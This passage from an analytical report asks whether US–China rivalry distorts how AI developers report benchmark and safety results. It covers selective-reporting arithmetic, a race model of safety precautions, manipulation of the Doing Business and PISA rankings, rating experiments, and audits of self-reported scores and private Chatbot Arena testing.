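| 40 | 4.1 points | −1.0 points |

Selective reporting can also reverse the true ranking. If A is truly 2 points worse than B, A still leads by about 0.8 points on its best 8 of 20 results. B's developer can do the same, and then each company publishes a table of accurate scores in which its own model wins. If the companies are from different countries, each country's newspapers can report a national lead. A reader who pooled both tables would get roughly the right answer, because the two selections bias the comparison in opposite directions.

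A spread of 3 points is modest, given that CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed by 6 points on one test and 34 on another. With a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing the best 8 of 20 results would give one of two equal models a lead of more than 9 points. But a developer would find it hard to explain away a 34-point gap on a test that matters to customers by pointing to a few better results elsewhere.

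A developer can select models as well as tests. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the 2025 Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If the scores of four versions of a model have a standard deviation of 2 points on each benchmark, reporting the best score each time adds about 2 points on average, though no single model available to customers would have all those scores.

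This arithmetic is the same whatever the developer's reason for selecting what to report. The developer may even have a good reason, such as publishing mainly coding tests for a coding model. Any effect of national rivalry would have to appear in which tests and rivals the developer leaves out.

### Races and the cost of caution

The theories discussed so far concern scores that already exist, while race models concern the earlier decision of how much time and effort to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known example, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

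Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

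Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when

s = Δ/e.

When enmity (e) is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can take precautions of at most 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.4 but enmity is halved, the chance falls to 20%.

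The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about capabilities. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Knowing nothing is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. A trusted leaderboard moves companies towards the public case, so the theory implies that accurate rankings could make a close race more dangerous.

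Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but letting it vary helps to separate national from commercial rivalry. If Stanford HAI's Arena gaps stand for Δ, the leader is 22 points ahead of the fourth American company and 39 ahead of the best Chinese one. The Chinese company would constrain the leader more than the fourth American company does only if it minded the leader's victory about 1.8 times as much. Compared with closer American rivals, it would have to mind even more. National enmity may well be that strong, but the theory doesn't establish that it is, and at equal enmity the domestic race matters more.

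Readers of the paper have objected that safety isn't always a handicap, because an AI that behaves unpredictably may be of little use to its owner. They have also noted that the model leaves out any government that could regulate the race. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their model is simple and mention uncertain information and varying levels of enmity as possible refinements. The biggest problem with applying it to benchmarks is that it assumes one race with one prize, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and can lose customers over a bad one.

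The model also deals with precautions rather than publication. To predict reporting from it, we have to assume that safety tests take up time before a release, so that a hurried company runs fewer of them. This is plausible for long tests with outside experts, but much less plausible for an automated test that takes an afternoon. A company could also run every test on time and still publish nothing.

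### Why a fearful government might demand more tests

A government can change the race because it can compel everyone under its authority. If the law requires precautions of at least 0.8 from every domestic company, each company's score drops by the same amount, so none falls behind another by complying. Companies that want to be careful but fear their domestic rivals might welcome such a law. Foreign companies could still overtake them, so a government is more likely to accept the lower scores if it believes its country has a comfortable lead.

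Fear also gives a government a use for accurate results that a company's marketing department doesn't have. An army that plans to rely on a model for cyber defence needs to know where the model fails, because it could lose a battle by trusting an inflated score. An agency that worries about terrorists using a model wants to know the most dangerous result a determined tester can get from it. Rivalry adds a second set of testers, since each country has the motive and expertise to find faults in the other's models. Two hostile testing bodies might together find more faults than a single neutral body with a small budget.

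The other theories support this argument at several points. In Dye's analysis, bad scores can stay hidden because outsiders don't know whether a developer has a result. A compulsory test removes that doubt. Public money for security tests could offset the underinvestment that Esposito and Zhang expect from private benchmark makers. CAISI's agreements to test models before release also fit the argument.

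A government that tests AI models out of fear may not publish the results. It has good reason to classify them, especially if they reveal a way to misuse a model or a weakness in one that its own agencies use.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The three explanations often predict the same thing, namely that developers publish flattering results. They differ on when developers do so and against whom.

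| What to observe | If national rivalry distorts reporting | If commerce explains the pattern | If security interest drives testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models chosen for comparison | Foreign models that the developer beats appear more often than their market position warrants | Developers choose the models that their customers might buy instead | Government testers seek out foreign models, and developers' own tables need not change |
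| Reporting after a national shock | Selection increases most in the countries concerned | Selection increases wherever customers might leave | New safety tests follow, though perhaps in secret |
| Firms with state backing | They select more, especially on tests that officials quote | They behave like other firms of similar size and market | They undergo more tests |
| Safety results | Embarrassing ones disappear | They follow customers' demands and legal duties | Tests multiply, but publication may not |

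To test whether national rivalry affects which models a developer includes in its comparison tables, a researcher should compare those models with the closest substitutes in ability, price and openness. If five of a model's ten closest substitutes are foreign, a table that lists mostly foreign ones needs explaining. Counting foreign models isn't enough, since a Chinese developer may include many American models simply because they are the best available, and an American one may leave out Chinese models because its customers can't use them. The researcher also has to fix the prediction in advance, because national rivalry could explain almost any table. A developer may include foreign models to beat them or omit them to avoid losing.

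The natural way to estimate the effect of a national shock is to compare the change in one group of developers with the change in another that faced the same market. If American companies covered 60% of a fixed list of safety tests before a shock and 45% after it, while European companies went from 58% to 53%, the estimated effect on the Americans would be a drop of 10 percentage points. The release of a strong Chinese model is a poor shock to use because it threatens sales as well as prestige. A presidential speech or a new national AI plan would be better, provided that it didn't also bring subsidies or new rules on testing.

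Governments tend to back companies that already score well and already talk about the national interest, so backed and unbacked firms may have differed before any money arrived. Comparing the same firm before and after the award accounts for some of that difference. A contest with a cut-off score would allow a better comparison, because firms just above and just below the line would have been nearly alike before the award. If only the winners then began to drop unfavourable tests, market conditions common to both groups would be unlikely to explain the change.

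Safety results are the hardest to interpret. A company may publish fewer of them because it skipped tests in a rush, because it hid the results out of pride, or because a government classified them. Records of which tests the company ran, and when, would separate the first explanation from the other two. Without such records, the most telling sign of national rivalry would be a company that stops publishing safety tests on which it loses to foreign models, but still publishes those on which it beats them or loses to domestic rivals. Commercial competition gives no obvious reason to treat foreign and domestic losses differently, unless customers do.

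## Evidence from experiments and from earlier national rankings

Governments competed over national rankings long before anyone ranked their countries' AI models. There are good records of how countries moved up and down two of these rankings, the World Bank's Doing Business index and the OECD's PISA school tests. Researchers have also run experiments in which they published ratings for some cities but not others, or told people different things about a country's rank. This evidence comes closest to a causal test, although none of it involves AI developers deciding what to report.

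### Governments and the Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, using measures such as the number of procedures and days needed to register one. The Bank put the first data online in 2002 and began ranking all the countries it covered in 2006. Bank staff had explained the appeal of a single rank in a paper: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

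Many governments wanted to rank higher on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) collects 51 press stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries about the index. Officials from half of these countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Russia, 120th in 2011, aimed for 20th by 2018. India's government drew up 46 policy proposals that followed the index's components almost exactly, and India later climbed 30 places in a single year.

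More than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Each reform also moved them up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the others, so they were probably choosing the reforms that would raise their rank most. It is hard to say how much the committees themselves achieved, because governments that were keener to reform may have been more likely to set one up.

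A better rank didn't necessarily make it easier for companies to operate. Doshi and colleagues cite a study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, which compared the index with surveys of firms. Some firms in countries that ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked higher. The index measured the law as written, and a government could improve the law without changing how officials handled permits, much as a developer can raise a benchmark score without improving its model.

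Publishing the ranks seems to have had a modest effect of its own. Doshi and colleagues tested whether business rules improved faster from 2006 than the existing trend predicted. The cost of starting a business fell by about 5% more than predicted, and the number of procedures by about 2% more. They found no clear change in waiting times or in the minimum capital that a new company needed. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes any break in 2006 harder to detect.

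They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone saw the same four economic facts about India, which was not named. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another learned that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, investors who saw the rank of 30th were 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. Those who saw no rank were almost as willing as the group that saw 30th, and 0.98 points more willing than the group that saw 130th.

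A bad rank therefore did harm, while a good one barely helped. The investors didn't treat a missing rank as bad news, although disclosure theory says buyers should. However, they had no reason to think anyone was hiding one.

A separate experiment with Indian citizens was closer to a test of national rivalry. The researchers told every participant that India ranked 130th but varied the rank they gave for China. Participants considered India's rank more important when they were told that China ranked high. A strong Chinese AI model could plausibly affect American voters in the same way. However, a government can improve its business ranking by rewriting its own rules, but it can raise its country's AI rank only by getting companies to build better models or report better scores.

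### How China got seven places back

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened inside the World Bank when a powerful member country disliked its rank. The investigators, from the law firm WilmerHale, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

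China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that this didn't reflect their reforms. In October 2017 the draft of the next edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries ranked close to it had improved more. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to work out China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff next considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped other countries with two cities in the data. In the end they looked for data points that were open to question and could be changed without affecting other countries' results. One concerned a law unique to China, on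 which experts disagreed. Changing three of them raised China's score by less than one point, and the published report ranked China 78th again.

The investigators concluded that Georgieva and aides to Kim had pressured staff, though they found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The investigators also said their report didn't imply misconduct by Chinese officials.

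In the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. They also withheld credit for three Azerbaijani reforms, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the list. Saudi Arabia had bought advisory services from the Bank, some on subjects the index covered. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts could look like payment for a better rank.

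The altered Chinese data stood for more than two and a half years in one of the world's most closely watched rankings before staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The World Bank (2021) ended the index on September 16, 2021.

This is strong evidence that concern about national rank can corrupt a published number, but the corruption happened inside the organisation that did the ranking. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a leaderboard or government institute that changed a score to please a country or a paying customer. That risk isn't remote, since Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. A developer that reports its own results could distort them without the ranking organisation's help. The failed two-cities idea also shows that a rule applied to everyone leaves much less room for favours than a judgement about a single case, and developers make many such judgements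 when they test their own models.

### Which parts of China sat the test

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, ranks school systems. China's results came from different places in different rounds.

| PISA round | Chinese regions ranked | Mathematics | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2012 | Shanghai | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | 6th | 10th | 27th |
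| 2018 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 1st | 1st | 1st |

China's earlier top results came from one rich city, but the British education magazine Tes reported the 2015 fall as China losing its place as the star of world education. Before the 2018 results, Schulte thought that the more varied sample probably explained the fall, and that replacing Guangdong with Zhejiang, a province known for excellent schools, might raise China's rank. China's rank did rise, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from the switch, because the published 2015 data don't separate the four regions.

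The OECD named the four regions and wrote that they were "far from representing China as a whole". Sixth Tone (2019), a Chinese news site, still began its report by saying that the world's best students were in China, "or at least in the country's most affluent areas". Other coverage dropped the qualification, according to NORRAG, an education policy network. The sample may have been narrow for an innocent reason. The PIE News' *China's PISA not representative, say experts* quotes an explanation that the education ministry was piloting the test before extending it across China.

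*Chinese high schools best in world* (2019), a post on a personal blog, makes a more serious allegation. It says that other provinces also took the test when Shanghai first came top, but that the authorities blocked their results. If so, China ran the test widely and published its best score, which is what critics suspect AI developers of doing. However, a blog post is weak evidence for this claim.

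Leaving out pupils can also raise a country's rank. The OECD's *Exclusions and coverage ratios* explains that an international survey has to test comparable populations. If a country's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, leaving out the weakest 5% of pupils raises its average by about 11 points. That can move it up several places in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. NORRAG mentions claims, which PISA denies, that PISA left out the children of China's internal migrants.

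Countries in PISA could choose only who took the test, whereas an AI developer chooses both the model version and the benchmarks. The PISA case is most useful for understanding how people read results, since journalists reported the scores of four Chinese regions as China's even though the official tables labeled them clearly.

### When a rating changes what people do

Since 2001, the United States has published an annual report rating other governments' efforts against human trafficking. Using data on about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to make trafficking a crime in any given year as countries outside it, after controls for factors such as civil liberties and what neighbouring countries had done.

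Countries with the worst rating were seven to eight times as likely as unrated countries to act. Even those with the best rating were about three times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep it. American aid made little difference by itself, so fear of losing money doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

However, Washington included countries where it had reliable information about a serious trafficking problem, rather than choosing at random, and some of these might have acted anyway. Kelley and Simmons found little sign that it had picked countries already about to pass a law, but they acknowledge that their statistics can't prove causation. They also point out that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. The report resembles CAISI's tests of Chinese models in that Washington grades foreigners in both, but CAISI grades companies, which may care more about customers than about Washington's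 opinion.

*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) provides firmer evidence from a randomized experiment on public ratings of Chinese cities. An environmental group scored 50 cities from 0 to 100 on whether they published the pollution information that national rules required, but released the scores of only 25, chosen at random. In the first year, the publicly rated cities scored about seven points higher than the others.

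*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) then followed the same cities for several years. Heavily polluting firms in the rated cities cut their violations by 37% compared with similar firms in the other cities, and air pollution was 8% to 10% lower. The effects therefore went beyond what the cities published online. But the researchers had picked cities they expected to respond well, and all of them answered to a central government that already required disclosure.

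The rating rewarded a city for publishing the required information, whether favorable or unfavorable. A capability leaderboard gives a developer no such reason to publish a poor score, but a public rating of AI companies' disclosure might. Competition for rank can therefore improve reporting if the ranking measures openness.

The most relevant experiment on companies is a nationwide randomised trial in China, reported in *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Monitoring by a non-governmental organisation led heavily polluting listed companies to improve their environmental disclosure. Like AI developers, these companies controlled information that outsiders wanted. But the pressure on them came from a domestic watchdog and was unrelated to China's international standing.

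### Experiments and polls on AI and nationality

The experiments on AI study its audience, because a developer has little reason to present a model as a national champion if nobody responds. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Half debated "DiscoveryAI", presented as an American model, and half debated "ZhengheAI", presented as a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each person's initial view.

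The Chinese label had no detectable effect on how persuasive the chatbot was, although the researchers had predicted it would make the chatbot less persuasive. Before the conversation, people had less trust in the Chinese model's intentions, but the label didn't affect their trust in how well it worked. This result counts against the idea that a Chinese developer needs extra benchmark wins to overcome American doubts about its competence. However, the researchers didn't ask people to rate the quality of the answers, and the invented companies had none of the reputation of DeepSeek or OpenAI. Both introductions also described the model as a national achievement, so the comparison can't show what national framing adds to a plain description.

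GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect on opinions, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, so the results can't show whether talk of a race weakens support for safety tests. They may also be dated, because Chinese AI was far less prominent in 2018 than it is now.

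In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026) reported a similar preference in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the appeal of different kinds of regulation in seven countries, including the United States and China, and found that on average people favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

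These results make it doubtful that voters are pushing companies to skip safety tests for the sake of national rank. They don't show whether mentioning China lowers support for the tests. To find out, a pollster would have to mention China to only a random half of the sample.

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world leader in developing AI. Among those who named a leader, three times as many chose China as the United States, although every 2026 estimate of the gap cited above put American models ahead. Most of the public evidently isn't following the leaderboards. If national rank does put pressure on developers, that pressure probably comes from officials and investors, who read the scores more closely and have more power over a company's prospects.

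## Audits of published capability scores

Officials and investors may read AI scores more closely than the public does, but they still depend on whoever produced the scores. Several research groups have audited published scores across many models, either by comparing different testers' results or by recording which benchmarks each developer advertises. One audit compares American and Chinese developers.

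### How many scores an outsider can check

*Evaluation Cards* draws on a catalogue of results from 30 organisations, gathered from common testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. The catalogue links the different names that sources use for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It leans towards English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models.

The results cover 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party reported a score. That party is often an outside tester. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had only outside results and six had only the developer's. The catalogue has scores from both the developer and an outside tester for only 180 pairs, or about 0.4% of the total. Agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, have the highest share of pairs scored only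 by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Repeating a test is harder still. *Evaluation Cards* counts 50,461 records (one benchmark can have several metrics), and 96.5% of them lack at least one setting that a tester would need. A record for an ordinary benchmark should give at least the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of the output. The length limit can greatly affect the score, because a model that reasons at length will fail questions if it is cut off. Agentic records should also describe the plan and limits of the run, but none did. In the 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outside tester, the developers' entries had none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries had 16.6% of them. Some developers may have published their settings in a document that the catalogue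 didn't capture, so a blank field doesn't prove that the developer withheld them.

Three organisations reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A Chinese model that scored 92% would be about seven points ahead of GPT-5 by the lowest result and about seven behind by the highest. Checking a claim that an American model beats a Chinese one therefore requires scores from a single tester, or at least the test settings used for each score.

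Such disagreements are common in the catalogue where several organisations scored the same model on the same metric. There were 181 such cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the catalogue's 5% threshold. Not all of these are true disagreements about one model. Hugging Face's score for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro was 20.9% and Arcadia Impact's was 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones.

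### Do Chinese developers exaggerate more?

The most direct test of a national difference is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a web publication from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) by SPAR fellow Sam Donahue. It compares developers' own scores with outside testers' scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the data came from Artificial Analysis (5,031 scores from its own tests), the website LLM Stats (2,315 developer-reported scores) and Epoch AI (353 scores, about half of them from developers). A language model grouped the different names for each company, model and benchmark, and repeated this three times for doubtful matches. Each match then received a grade based on whether the model version, benchmark version and test method agreed. By March 2026 this had produced 194 usable pairs, on only 15 benchmarks.

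The developers' own scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than the independent ones (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.29). If both groups exaggerated by the same amount, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 29% of the time. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.13, also above the threshold, from another test that compares the ranks of the gaps instead of their averages.

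The test may be too weak to detect a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two groups exaggerate equally. As a rough check, the published interval implies that the gaps for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If half the pairs came from each country, the estimated difference between the countries would have a margin of error of about 3 points, and the test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. A p-value of 0.29 would then correspond to an observed difference of about 1.6 points, and the true difference could plausibly be as large as 4.7 points, or 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

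To show that the groups are practically equal, a researcher would have to decide in advance which difference is too small to matter, say 1 point, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Reducing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 1,800 pairs, and probably more, since several pairs can come from the same model and aren't independent. Even with 194 pairs, the test would almost certainly have detected it if Chinese developers had exaggerated by 10 points more than American ones, so a difference that large is unlikely.

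An audit of the project also found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary limits for excluding outliers. SPAR describes an example pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. Most gaps may be small, with a few very large ones pulling up the average.

The 5-point average also does not measure dishonesty, because a developer usually knows how to get the best out of its own model, while an outside tester uses the same set-up for everyone. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that results for OpenAI's o1 on programming tests varied widely with the software used to run them. Scores can also change from day to day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday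 tasks on leading models every day in the second half of August 2026. Scores moved enough to change the ranking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 frequently swapped the top three places. On the other hand, if a developer trains a model on the test questions, both its own score and the outside tester's rise, so the comparison finds no gap, a limit that SPAR acknowledges.

Epoch AI found little exaggeration on GPQA-Diamond. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own. None of the differences was significant. The five American scores were on average 1.6 points above Epoch's and the two Chinese ones 0.1 points above. (Mistral, the French company, hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one that the company had endorsed.)

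Each of these comparisons could easily have missed a 5-point exaggeration, because Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's by an average of 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2. That is clearly less than SPAR's average. Scores on GPQA-Diamond may be hard to exaggerate because so many outsiders run the test. The sample includes only two Chinese models, which is far too few to compare countries.

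### The size of the American lead

SPAR put the American lead at 1.4% to 6.8% in February 2026. The highest figure comes from Artificial Analysis's index, and Epoch AI's index gives 3% to 5%. The lowest comes from a new index that Donahue built by applying item response theory only to outside results.

Donahue attributes the 1.4% gap to the absence of inflated self-reported scores. This is doubtful, because Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests and its index shows the widest gap. Also, if American and Chinese developers exaggerate by similar amounts, removing the exaggeration shouldn't narrow the gap. The three indexes more likely disagree because they use different tasks and scales. As with Arena's points, a percentage on an item response scale depends on where its makers put zero.

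All three indexes put the United States ahead, and on at least one of them the lead is larger than the measurement uncertainty. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (interval 148.8 to 157.2) and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6 (interval 141.0 to 147.2), and the intervals don't overlap. The size of the lead varies by index, so a politician can find support for saying that China trails by 2% or by 6%. The average excess in self-reported scores is about as large as the whole lead, so comparing one country's self-reported scores with the other's independent ones could erase the lead or double it.

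### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The best-known case dates from early 2025 and involves Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want.

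Singh and colleagues counted 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing. Academic laboratories tested no models this way, and the researchers suspect that only some developers knew they could.

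To measure the benefit of submitting more than one model to Arena, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That 38-point difference is almost as large as the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026.

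Luck alone can account for much of such a gain. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points. If a developer submitted 27 such copies, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the gain. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but their figures are hard to use because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

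Most of the paper's lead researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to users less often than its commercial rivals. Their interest is a reason to treat their criticism of Arena's motives with care, but it doesn't change the fact that picking the best of several scores tends to inflate the result.

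Private testing also gave developers more data on what Arena's users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers replaced part of a model's training data with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena's ranking, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

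Because most leading Chinese models have open weights, this imbalance probably helped American companies against Chinese ones. But nationality doesn't explain the imbalance well. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, was among the developers whose models Arena showed least often. Meta, which used private testing most, released its models with open weights. The developers that gained most were large companies with many models, as one would expect if commercial influence mattered more than nationality.

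Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private result and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules still allow private testing but require new votes afterwards. The new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, since a lucky score is unlikely to repeat. The developer still benefits from finding the version that Arena's users like best, which may also be good for customers if they get the same version.

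### Which benchmarks developers advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks mentioned in 11 large developers' announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one model's announcement. Even the most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

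Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it as evidence of "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers advertised their own models with at least 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, and OpenAI had made ten of these.

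Four of the 11 developers were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and they favoured different benchmarks than the seven American and European developers did. The table ranks each benchmark by popularity within each group.

| Benchmark | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
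| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The split between countries in the first two columns of ranks is much the same as the split between closed and open-weight models of any nationality in the last two, so it may not mean that each country's developers avoid the other's best subjects. LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro were popular for open-weight models, and GPQA-Diamond and MMMU for closed ones. Openness doesn't explain everything, since MMMU ranked 30th among Chinese developers but 11th for open-weight models in general. Chinese companies may have released more text-only models, which would give them no reason to report a test with images.

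Even within a country, each developer mostly advertised tests that its domestic rivals didn't. Among Western developers, 70.3% of the benchmarks were used by only one company, compared with 64.7% among Chinese developers. Chinese developers seem slightly more uniform in their choices, since a group of only four companies would be expected to overlap less. Choosing different tests from domestic rivals makes more sense for a company that wants to stand out from every competitor than for one that cares above all about its country's standing.

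Baack and colleagues relied on announcements from a single year and left out model cards, where developers publish many more results. This omission probably explains why none of the 231 benchmarks measures safety. One person classified the benchmarks, though all three researchers discussed the results. They conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress that serves their market position. The data fit this conclusion, but announcements don't record why a company chose a test.

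Developers can omit a benchmark score for reasons other than national competition. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, two benchmarks with no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. MMLU is nearly saturated, with several leading models already scoring above 90, which could explain its omission even if an Indian official might suspect American companies of avoiding a comparison. The paper adds that developers may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

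One way to limit cherry-picking is to compare models only on benchmarks that several developers advertise. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar rule to choose which benchmarks to check for errors, keeping those that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports from two American and three Chinese companies. The paper assumes that the companies chose their benchmarks independently, but they can read each other's reports and may copy a rival's list so that customers can compare the models. The rule also misses any test that all five companies left out because their models did badly on it.

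### Domestic rivals and foreign ones

The clearest signs of leaderboard competition in these audits come from three American companies. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it the next day. On March 4, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once. Commercial rivalry is enough to explain the race between these companies, without national competition.

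Similar behaviour in the United States and China doesn't rule out national rivalry as a cause. If both governments prize a high rank, developers in both countries might exaggerate their scores by the same amount, and comparing them would show no difference. A better comparison group would be developers that compete for the same customers under much less national pressure. Epoch's sample has only one candidate, Mistral, which may also face national pressure because France has ambitions in AI.

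The audits also describe a period as a whole, so they can't show whether reporting changed when national attention grew. Sorting Donahue's pairs by country and release date for a before-and-after comparison would leave about 50 pairs in each of the four groups. The estimated change would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, larger than the average exaggeration. A bigger sample of published scores still wouldn't include results that a developer withheld. Finding those requires running the benchmarks that the developer left out, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

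## Audits of published safety tests

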